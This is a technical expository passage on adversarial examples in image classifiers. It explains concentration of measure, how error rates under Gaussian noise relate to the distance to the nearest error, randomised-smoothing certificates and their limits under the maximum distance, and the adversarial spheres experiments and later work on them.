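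The word "many" is the more serious mistake, and a short calculation refutes it. Take a random data point x and an independent standard Gaussian point z, choose a number σ between 0 and 1, and form the perturbed point

x′ = √(1 − σ²) · x + σz.

1. Each coordinate of x′ is the sum of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 − σ² and σ². The variances add up to 1, so x′ is itself a standard Gaussian point.
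2. The probability that x′ lies in D is therefore δ, whatever the value of σ.
3. That probability is also an average over x. For each x, some share of its perturbed versions lands in D, and the average of those shares is δ.

For small σ, the distance from x to x′ is close to σ√d. In 3,072 dimensions, σ = 0.084 gives a distance of about 4.65. When δ is 1%, 99% of points have a disagreement within that distance. But averaged over all starting points, only 1% of random perturbations of that size land on a disagreement, exactly the same rate as without any perturbation.

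An average of 1% also limits how many points can have disagreements at most of their perturbed versions. If f and g disagreed on over half of the perturbed versions for more than 2% of points, the average would exceed 1%. So for at least 98% of points, f and g agree on at least half of the perturbed versions. By the same reasoning, they disagree on more than a tenth of the perturbed versions for at most a tenth of points.

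These limits are loose. In the half-space example, about nine-tenths of the perturbed points that land in the disagreement region also started there, so an input in the middle of the data contributes almost nothing to the average.

The exact result depends on the factor √(1 − σ²) in the formula. Without it, the noise makes the points about 0.35% longer on average. Lengths in 3,072 dimensions vary so little that, if f and g disagreed on the longest 1% of inputs, this increase would make them disagree on about 2% of the perturbed ones.

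Disagreements can make up a negligible share of points and still include one nearby, because a space with thousands of dimensions has thousands of independent directions to move in. Reaching a half-space from the median point takes a move of 2.33 in one particular direction. A random perturbation of length 4.65 is twice as long, but it is spread across 3,072 directions and typically moves only about 0.084 in that one.

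Trained networks show the same gap between searching for a perturbation that changes the label and sampling one at random. In the experiments of *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), random perturbations changed an image's label only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation of the same image.

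*TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a digit-recognition network that computed with 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers, a reduction engineers often make so that a model can run on a phone. The two networks gave the same label to all 10,000 MNIST test images. The researchers then ran a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly mutates an input and keeps the mutants that produce new activity inside the network. The fuzzer found a disagreement near 70% of the test images they tried. A random search with the same number of mutations found none.

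The neighbourhoods in that experiment were large, which limits what it shows about the theorem. The fuzzer could change any pixel by up to 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by that much moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11.2, about the distance between two random points in the cube. The neighbourhoods were also defined by the maximum distance (the largest change to any one pixel), under which the cube has essentially no concentration. The result is good evidence that classifiers can agree perfectly on a test set and still disagree near most of its images, and that random sampling can miss these disagreements. It provides little evidence on whether concentration of measure caused them.

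### What the theorem needs

The disagreement set D must have positive probability. If f and g differ only at the origin, D has measure zero, and a typical input in 3,072 dimensions is about 55 away from it. In a fixed dimension, a tiny positive probability δ is enough, but if δ shrinks exponentially as d grows, the distance to the nearest disagreement can remain a constant fraction of a typical input's length.

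For the 32-bit and 16-bit networks, zero disagreements in 10,000 trials suggest that δ is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But the theorem requires a lower limit on δ, which a test with no disagreements cannot provide. Without the fuzzer's results, we could not rule out that the two networks were identical everywhere.

The data must also be spread over many dimensions. Suppose that only k of the d coordinates vary, each with the standard normal distribution, and that the rest are always zero. The theorem still holds, so half of all points are still within 2.33 of a 1% disagreement set. But the typical length is now about √k instead of √d. For k = 100, a distance of 2.33 is 23% of the typical length, and for k = 10 it is 74%, which is not a small perturbation. Storing such data as images with more pixels does not lower these percentages, because the extra coordinates do not increase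 k.

*Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applies this to real data. It argues that if a classifier with a complicated boundary performs well in high dimensions, the data must occupy a region of very small dimension, and a good approximation on that region may be enough. This inference is weaker for adversarial examples than for ordinary accuracy, because two classifiers can agree everywhere on a thin sheet of data and disagree immediately beside it. Those disagreements have measure zero under the data distribution, so the theorem neither implies them nor rules them out.

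Separate clusters cause a different failure. Suppose two Gaussian clouds of equal size have centres 1,000 apart, and f and g disagree on 2% of the first cloud and none of the second. Overall they disagree on 1% of inputs, but half of all inputs are hundreds of units from any disagreement. The remedy is to treat each cloud separately. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) does this with two classes, applying the Gaussian inequality to each. Here, at least half of the first cloud's points are within 2.05 of a disagreement, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the second cloud.

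Finally, the data must concentrate under the chosen distance. The maximum distance is as unhelpful for Gaussian data as for the cube. Two random Gaussian points in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 5.2 apart by this measure. In the half-space example, the median point is 2.33 from a disagreement, which is 45% of that typical distance.

The same problem arises with the many image generators that turn a list of independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. The theorem then applies to the lists rather than to the pictures, so a small change to a typical list leads to a picture on which f and g disagree. How much the picture changes depends on the generator. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor L, half of all generated pictures are within 2.33L, in pixel space, of a picture on which f and g disagree. If there is no limit on the stretching, the pictures made from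 the original and changed lists may look nothing alike.

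## What random noise reveals about the nearest disagreement

The theorem for Gaussian data applies only to inputs spread over many dimensions, and photographs may not be. Adding noise avoids this problem. For any image x, the noise is an independent random number added to each of its d values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around x, however unusual x is, so the Gaussian results apply to that cloud.

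### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that a classifier labels x correctly but mislabels a share p of its noisy copies, and that the noise never changes what the picture shows. Suppose also that the error set is a half-space whose flat boundary is at distance r from x. A noisy copy is then an error exactly when the noise moves it more than r towards the boundary. The noise in that one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so this happens with probability 1 − Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p gives

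distance to the nearest error = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

If Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on a share p = 1% of noisy copies, and the error set is a half-space, the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance does not depend on the dimension d, but the length of a typical noise vector is about σ√d, which is 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions and 39 in 150,528. At the higher resolution, a random move of length 39 causes an error about 1% of the time, while a move of just over 0.23 straight towards the boundary always causes one. The same calculation works for two classifiers if p is the share of noisy copies on which they disagree and the disagreement set is a half-space.

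### The image at the centre of the cloud

Without the half-space assumption, the formula can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose the classifier is right at every point within 38.96 of x and wrong everywhere beyond. In 150,528 dimensions with σ = 0.1, the lengths of the noise vectors have a mean of 38.80 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of the noisy copies land farther than 38.96 from x. The error rate in noise is the same as before, but the nearest error is now 38.96 from x instead of 0.23.

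The Gaussian inequality still holds in this example because it applies to the noisy copies of x, not to x itself. It guarantees that at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an error, and here the median copy is 0.16 away. But x is not typical of its noisy copies, since fewer than one in 10²⁷ lands within 38 of it. Under the inequality, a small share of the copies can be far from every error, and that share can include all the copies near x.

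The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error. A tiny pocket of errors right beside x would catch almost no noisy copies, so p would barely change. The error rate in noise therefore can neither prove nor rule out an error close to x. Experiments are needed to determine whether the formula works for real networks.

### Measured distances in trained networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues report such experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They used three networks for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each collection, one network had ordinary training and another trained on noisy images. The third CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates as training proceeds.

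For each test image, the researchers found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to 2.33σ, as the half-space formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. These distances are upper limits because PGD can miss a closer error.

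This result fits the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. It counts against the 2013 guess that errors lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, because such pockets would put errors much closer to the images than one would predict from the error rate under noise. The evidence is not conclusive, since PGD follows the slope of the network's output and might never find a tiny pocket.

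The error rate for one wrong label gives no information about the distance to errors with other labels. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

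Ford and colleagues also tested the version that the Gaussian inequality guarantees. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for errors near each copy. In all five networks, the median copy was almost as far from an error as the inequality allows for that network's error rate in noise. So these networks can become noticeably more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors on them.

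### Training on noise and training on attacks

Noise training and adversarial training both moved errors further from the clean images and increased the amount of noise the networks could tolerate. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training on distance.

Neither comes close to eliminating errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

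Strong robustness requires far lower error rates. On ImageNet photographs, a Euclidean change of 5 is barely visible. For the nearest error to be that far away, the formula requires an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ under noise with σ = 0.6. The ImageNet network trained on noise of that size mislabelled 40% of noisy test images.

An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the pattern. It resists changes that are small in maximum distance, but under random noise with σ = 0.3 it mislabels 22% of digits, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel value, which cancels small changes but not large ones. A threshold is far from linear, so we should not expect the half-space formula to hold.

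Measuring accuracy in noise is also a quick way to test proposed defences. Several published defences for ImageNet had only hidden the gradients that attacks follow and left the errors in place. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed the problem without any attack.

Training with noise may work by teaching the network how to classify points just beside the data, which ordinary training images don't cover. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. After ordinary training, they could find adversarial errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes to a human. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of these errors, and those that remained tended to be near the true boundary.

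### Voting over noisy copies

The noise-to-distance formula can also give a guarantee, for a different classifier. Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g that decides by vote. To label x, f labels many noisy copies of x, and g outputs the most common label. Let p now be the winning label's share of the vote, and suppose it is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

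σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees with smaller radii. The proof for this one compares two overlapping clouds.

1. Move x by a vector v of length r, so that its cloud of noisy copies moves too. Let A be the set of inputs to which f gives the winning label. A holds a share p of the old cloud, and g keeps its label if A holds more than half of the new one.
2. Since f could be any classifier, look for the worst case, which is the set that holds a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one.
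3. Let t be how far a point lies from x in the direction of v. The new cloud's density there, divided by the old cloud's density, is exp((2rt − r²)/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on t and increases with it.
4. The worst set therefore consists of the points with the lowest t. It is a half-space with its boundary at t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
5. The centre of the new cloud is closer to that boundary by r, so the half-space holds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the new cloud. This is more than one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

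No larger radius can follow from p alone, because f might be exactly that half-space.

If σ = 0.1 and the winning label gets 99% of the vote, the radius is 0.23, the same number as before. That number was only an estimate of the distance to f's nearest error and could be badly wrong, but g is guaranteed to keep its label within that distance. In the example with errors only beyond 38.96, the vote share alone still guarantees just 0.23, although g keeps its label out to about 3.6 because x has to move that far before half of its noisy copies are errors.

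If two smoothed classifiers give x the same label, they cannot disagree at any point closer to x than the smaller of their two certified radii.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images. The table gives their results for 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

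| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These results would be impossible if photographs were spread evenly through the cube. The classifier in the second row is wrong on 43% of photographs, so for evenly spread data, the cube bound would put at least 99% of inputs within a distance of 1 from an error. But 37% of the photographs have no error within that distance, assuming that such a small change never alters what a photograph shows.

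The radius does not depend directly on d, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it can grow with image size because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a noisy 224×224 photograph produces a 56×56 photograph and reduces the noise to a quarter of its standard deviation. The larger version can therefore take four times the σ, which gives four times the radius. Typical distances in the cube also grow by a factor of four, so the radius stays the same relative to them.

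### Why the maximum distance is harder

Changing every pixel value by m produces a change of Euclidean length m√d. A Euclidean certificate of radius R therefore covers every change that alters no pixel value by more than R/√d. For a 224×224 photograph and a radius of 1, this limit is 0.0026, or about two-thirds of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly test attacks that change pixel values by up to 8 steps. Covering those would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. To certify that radius with 100,000 samples, the noise would need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

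Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Three papers in 2020 showed that no kind of noise can help much for the maximum distance.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in the total has standard deviation σ√d, so if the winning label has 99% of the vote, the threshold is at most a fixed multiple of σ√d away. Raising every value by ε raises the total by εd, so an ε equal to a fixed multiple of σ/√d is enough to flip the vote. With two labels and a 99% vote, no such noise can certify a prediction against changes of more than 7.1σ/√d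 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise certifies it up to 2.33σ/√d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) measures a shift by its largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ∞ distance, and allows the noise in different pixels to be dependent. To protect every possible base classifier against a shift, the noise must make the shifted and unshifted distributions hard to tell apart. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a shift of length ε√d, so the noise in that direction must have a spread of at least that order. At least d/2 perpendicular directions allow shifts of about that length, so the total squared noise must grow at least as fast as ε²d², or an average of ε²d per pixel value. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise hides the image when d is large enough.

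Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) regarded that result as only indirect evidence, because it limits the noise and not the accuracy. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* let the noise vary with the input, and required only that some base classifier can tell apart the clouds of noisy copies around any two inputs that are at least 1 apart. Under the maximum distance, this includes two images that differ in a single pixel value, black in one and white in the other. But robustness requires the clouds of two images that differ by ε in every value to overlap heavily. With Gaussian noise, the overlap depends only on Euclidean distance, which is 1 for the first pair and ε√d for the second, so ε must be of order 1/√d or smaller. Yang and colleagues proved that no other noise improves on this by more than a constant factor.

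All three results limit what a vote share can certify. They do not show that every classifier has errors that close, and a particular smoothed network may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Using more information about the base classifier can avoid this limit, but Yang and colleagues note that an existing method of this kind was 100 times slower.

For Euclidean distance, the certified radius does not shrink with dimension at a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a Euclidean version of the problem, based on Wu and colleagues' 2021 bound. That bound limits the certified radius to less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ in every dimension.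 The bound shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the progress in smoothing since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. One successful approach first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The cleaned image can still differ from the original in ways that lead the classifier to make mistakes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the noise it handled worst and reported the best certified Euclidean results so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

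The formula is still in use, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the same Gaussian bound. The amount of computation required is now a major concern, as the title suggests. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100,000 noisy copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a model to predict the radius instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network.

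The main alternative, which needs no noise, is to build a network in which no layer increases the distance between two inputs. A small change to the image can then cause only a small change in the scores for each label, so the winning label's lead gives a certified radius with no sampling and no chance of a false certificate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, their network certified 41.2% of photographs at a radius of 0.14. A second version, trained for radius 1, certified 22.4% at that radius, up from 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison. Cohen and colleagues certified far more in 2019, 37% at the same radius, but their guarantee had a small chance of error. On CIFAR-10, the best of the new networks had an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of images at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42.

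## The concentric spheres experiment

Nobody can write down the probability distribution that photographs come from. Researchers can count a network's errors on test photographs and search for more errors nearby, but they can't check whether an altered photograph could come from that distribution, or whether a perfect classifier exists. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided these problems by inventing a task with two classes: points on a sphere of radius 1, and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Given a point's coordinates, a network has to decide which sphere it is on. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions.

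### A task with a known answer

The researchers generated each data point by drawing 500 independent standard normal numbers, dividing the resulting vector by its length, and multiplying it by 1 or 1.3 with equal probability. This makes all points on a given sphere equally likely. The true label depends only on a point's length, and the boundary farthest from both spheres is a sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from every data point. The researchers could also change the number of dimensions while keeping everything else the same. They call the radius of 1.3 a bit arbitrary and did not study how the results depend on the gap between the spheres.

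The task could also test the popular explanation that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of the space that real data occupy. On this view, a network mislabels an altered photograph because the alteration makes it unlike any real photograph. With spheres, the manifold is known exactly, so a search for errors can be confined to it.

Gilmer and colleagues kept the search for adversarial examples on the sphere by adding one step to projected gradient descent. After each move towards the wrong label, the search rescales the point to its original length. Because the altered point stays on its sphere, it keeps its true label and is exactly as likely as the starting point. If the network labelled the starting point correctly, all three definitions of an adversarial example are then equivalent, without having to assume that a small change preserves the true label.

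The search has two versions. One stops at the first error it finds, which gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. The other continues, at any distance, until it can't make the network more confident in a wrong answer.

### Errors that 20 million samples missed

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers trained the network for a million steps with 50 new points per step, or 50 million points in total. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and observed no errors, which means that, with 95% confidence, its overall error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

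The search nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the nearest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. A typical point is therefore far closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample. These errors lie on the data manifold, so they can't be caused by being off it.

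Sampling missed the errors because they occupy very little volume. Random two-dimensional slices through the centre also almost never come near the worst errors, and on such slices the network's boundary is close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. On a slice that contains one of the worst errors, the boundary is badly distorted, and the network confidently assigns some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors, it mislabels the whole circle where the slice meets the outer sphere.

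If the search can leave the sphere, the nearest point with the wrong label is even closer. For a starting point on the inner sphere, it is 0.08 away on average and has a norm of about 1.07. The network's boundary is therefore only about half as far from a typical inner point as the ideal boundary is.

The effect requires high dimension. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to produce a network with no visible errors. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in various dimensions, searching for errors from 100 random starting points each time. Below 100 dimensions, every network eventually reached a stage where the search found no errors. (An earlier draft put the highest dimension where this happened at about 60.) In 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7, and in 500 dimensions at about 0.18. These distances are upper limits, and a failed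 search does not prove that no errors exist.

More training would probably not have removed the errors in 500 dimensions. On fresh data, the average loss, which training minimises, had already fallen below 10⁻⁹, while the distance to an error had not changed.

### A network whose boundary is an ellipsoid

The boundary of a ReLU network is too complicated to describe with a formula, so the researchers also studied a simpler design, the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its weighted sum. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one learned number and adds a second learned number. The sign of the result decides the label.

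For any setting of the weights, one can rotate the coordinate axes so that the boundary takes the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates of the input and the α's depend only on the weights. This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1 and to the outer sphere if it is above 1.

Such a network classifies every point correctly if and only if all its coefficients lie between 1/R², which is 0.592, and 1, where R is 1.3. On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the network's sum is a weighted average of the α's. If every α is at most 1, the sum cannot exceed 1 at any inner point. If some αᵢ is greater than 1, the network misclassifies the point where the i-th axis meets the inner sphere. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R², so by the same reasoning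 every α must be at least 1/R².

With 1,000 hidden units and an unlimited supply of new training points in 500 dimensions, the network learned a perfect classifier. All 500 coefficients were in the required range.

With a fixed training set of a million points, it did not, although 10 million random test points from each sphere again revealed no errors. Gilmer and colleagues report in the text that 325 of this network's 500 coefficients are wrong and that its estimated error rate is 10⁻²⁰, but a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The caption's figures match the text of an earlier draft, so they may be left over from a previous run. In both versions, most of the coefficients are wrong and the error rate is far too small to detect by sampling.

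Wrong coefficients cause so few classification errors because their errors cancel. Suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 1.3, which is too large, and the other half are 0.3, which is too small. Every coefficient is wrong, but a random point has about half of its squared length in each group. On the inner sphere, the sum is therefore close to the average coefficient, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03. On the outer sphere, the mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The threshold of 1 is about six standard deviations from either mean, and the error rate on the inner sphere is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

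The errors are still nearby. An inner point becomes an error once the first group holds 70% of its squared length instead of the usual 50%. The median point has to move only 0.21 to get there, which is 15% of the distance between two random points.

To estimate the error rate of a trained quadratic network, Gilmer and colleagues use the central limit theorem. A random inner point is a Gaussian vector u divided by its length, so it is an error exactly when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so this sum has mean m and variance s², where

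m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)².

If the sum is roughly normal, the error rate is about Φ(m/s). In the example with coefficients of 1.3 and 0.3, m is −100 and s is 17, which gives an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹, a hundred times the exact value. The researchers found that the estimate tracked error rates large enough to measure, but they warn that its accuracy this far into the tail is unclear, so a figure like 10⁻²⁰ is only a rough guide.

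Many sets of coefficients have a suitable average and a moderate spread, and training on a finite sample does little to favor a perfect set. The researchers demonstrated this by starting a quadratic network with every coefficient in the right range and then training it as before. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training rewards confidence on typical points, and some of the network's added confidence came from coefficients moving out of range.

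A network can ignore half of the input and still make very few errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units must have at least 1,000 zero coefficients, so it cannot classify every point correctly. After training, its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Making errors extremely rare may therefore take a much smaller network than eliminating them.

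### A limit on the mean distance

The theorem in the paper applies to any classifier. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, with p at least one half, and let E be the set of inner points that it gets wrong. The mean distance from a random inner point to E is then at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

The proof compares E with a cap.

1. By Lévy's inequality, a cap with the measure of E leaves the largest share of points further than ε away, for every ε. Adding up these shares gives the mean distance, so a cap also has the largest mean distance.
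2. Put the cap at the north pole and let its edge be at latitude θ₀. A point at a lower latitude θ reaches the cap by going due north, a distance of θ₀ − θ along the surface.
3. By symmetry, the average latitude of a random point is zero. The mean distance is therefore θ₀, plus a small correction because points inside the cap count as zero and not as negative.
4. The height of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. The cap has measure 1 − p, so its edge is at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. At small angles, latitude in radians and height are almost equal, so θ₀ is about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d too.

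The limit also holds for straight-line distance. In the second step, Gilmer and colleagues use a looser estimate with an extra factor of √2, which does not change the order of the limit. The correction in the third step matters only when accuracy is close to one half. At exactly one half, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, but the mean distance to a hemisphere is 0.4/√d.

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the mean distance to an error is at most about 0.10. The table gives the limit for other error rates.

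| Error rate on the inner sphere, d = 500 | Mean distance to an error is at most | As a share of the typical distance between points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 15% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 19% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 29% |

The theorem also shows that a large mean distance to the nearest error implies a low error rate. If the ReLU network in 100 dimensions really had a mean distance of 0.7, its error rate on the inner sphere was at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

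The distance fell from 0.7 in 100 dimensions to 0.18 in 500, which is more than the increase in dimension alone explains. At a fixed error rate, multiplying the dimension by five divides the limit by about √5, which would reduce 0.7 to roughly 0.3. The rest of the fall must come from a higher error rate or from errors in less favourable places.

### How close trained networks come to the limit

The theorem gives only an upper limit on distance, and a classifier's errors could be much closer, as the disagreements between two linear classifiers were. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained networks come near the limit on the spheres.

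Gilmer and colleagues compared trained models with the theoretical curve. They trained three network designs, including the quadratic network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, on training sets of five sizes. At various points during training, they measured the error rate and the mean distance to an error. For all three designs, the mean distance was close to the theoretical maximum for the measured error rate. A few networks appeared to exceed this maximum slightly, which the researchers attributed to measurement noise.

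Such different networks agree surprisingly closely. Only caps reach the limit exactly, so the errors of these networks must be nearly as far from typical points as a cap of the same measure would be. Like the noise experiments of Ford, Gilmer and colleagues on photographs, this is evidence against the idea that errors are scattered in tiny pockets throughout the space.

The comparison covers only networks that made enough errors for their error rates to be estimated. The fully trained network from the first experiment was too accurate to include, but it seems to fall short of the limit. A cap at the mean distance found for this network, 0.18, would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere. About 300 of 10 million samples should then have landed in it, but none of the samples was an error. For an error rate below 3 in 10 million, the limit is at least 0.22, so this network's errors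 were closer to typical points than they had to be. The gap is even larger if the search missed the nearest errors.

### Two conclusions about the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to make a network robust on this dataset is to reduce its error rate. If a network's errors are already as far from typical points as its error rate allows, rearranging them can't move them further. The reduction also has to be enormous because, as with Gaussian data, cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in a million only doubles the distance. A network that falls short of the limit, as the first one seems to, could gain some distance without making fewer errors.

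The second conclusion is that adversarial errors are ordinary errors. The same inequality applies to the set of correctly classified points. If accuracy on the inner sphere is 99% in 500 dimensions, at least half of all the errors are within 0.011 of a correctly classified point, and at least 95% are within 0.043. Almost any error found by random testing is therefore also a small perturbation of a correctly classified point. The errors that a search finds on the sphere are as likely under the data distribution as any other point. Gilmer and colleagues infer that no sign of tampering can be found that would distinguish adversarial examples. This holds only for searches that stay on the sphere, because a point moved off it, for example to length 1.07, can be detected by its length.

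Neither conclusion implies that robustness is impossible. A classifier that compares a point's length with 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere, and moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot change its answer. The theorem does not limit this classifier because its error set is empty. One of the networks in the study learned a perfect classifier from data alone. Most of the others stopped at a very small error rate, which in high dimensions is still too large for robustness.

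Gilmer and colleagues did not try to compare the spheres with the geometry of natural images, and when they tested handwritten digits, they found that robustness could improve at the same error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook that presents the sphere theorem, concludes that the theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Later work on the same task

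The theorem holds however a network was trained, but training affects where the network's errors lie. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, using between about 4,000 and 65,000 training points. The network did well on fresh test points, but it misclassified every training point after the researchers moved it straight across the 0.1 gap to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label.

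A training point moved in this way looks like any other random point on its new sphere, so the geometry of the sphere can't explain the result. A fresh test point moved the same way also becomes a random point on the other sphere, but the network rarely misclassifies it. The errors occur directly across from the training points. Nagarajan and Kolter were mainly interested in uniform convergence, a standard way of proving that a network's accuracy on training data carries over to new data. It requires every network that training might produce to perform similarly on almost every possible training set. The moved points form an ordinary training set on which the network is always wrong, so proofs of this type fail here.

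Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to the design of the network. A ReLU network usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the output has the same sign everywhere along a ray from the centre. The network must therefore give a point the same label as the point in the same direction on the other sphere, so it misclassifies one of them.

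Bachmann and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks with a bias only at the output. Suppose the radii are 1 and 1.11 and the network has learned to output exactly +1 on inner training points and −1 on outer ones. After the points move across the gap, the outputs become

- 1.11 − 0.11c for a point that started on the inner sphere, where the correct sign is now negative, and
- −0.90 + 0.10c for a point that started on the outer sphere, where the correct sign is now positive.

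The number c is the same for every point and increases with the size of the bias and the amount of training data. If c is below about 9.1, the network gets all the moved points wrong. Between 9.1 and 10.1, it gets right only those from the outer sphere, and above 10.1 it gets them all right. In experiments in 100 dimensions, accuracy jumped at the predicted sample sizes. A larger bias had the same effect without extra data, including in an ordinary network with 1,000 units per layer.

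The researchers attribute the effect to the combination of an unusual dataset, in which only a point's distance from the center matters, and networks that tend to rely on direction. They conclude that the effect does not carry over directly to other datasets. This does not affect the theorem about mean distance, but it is a reason not to assume that errors are distributed the same way in networks trained on photographs as in networks trained on spheres.

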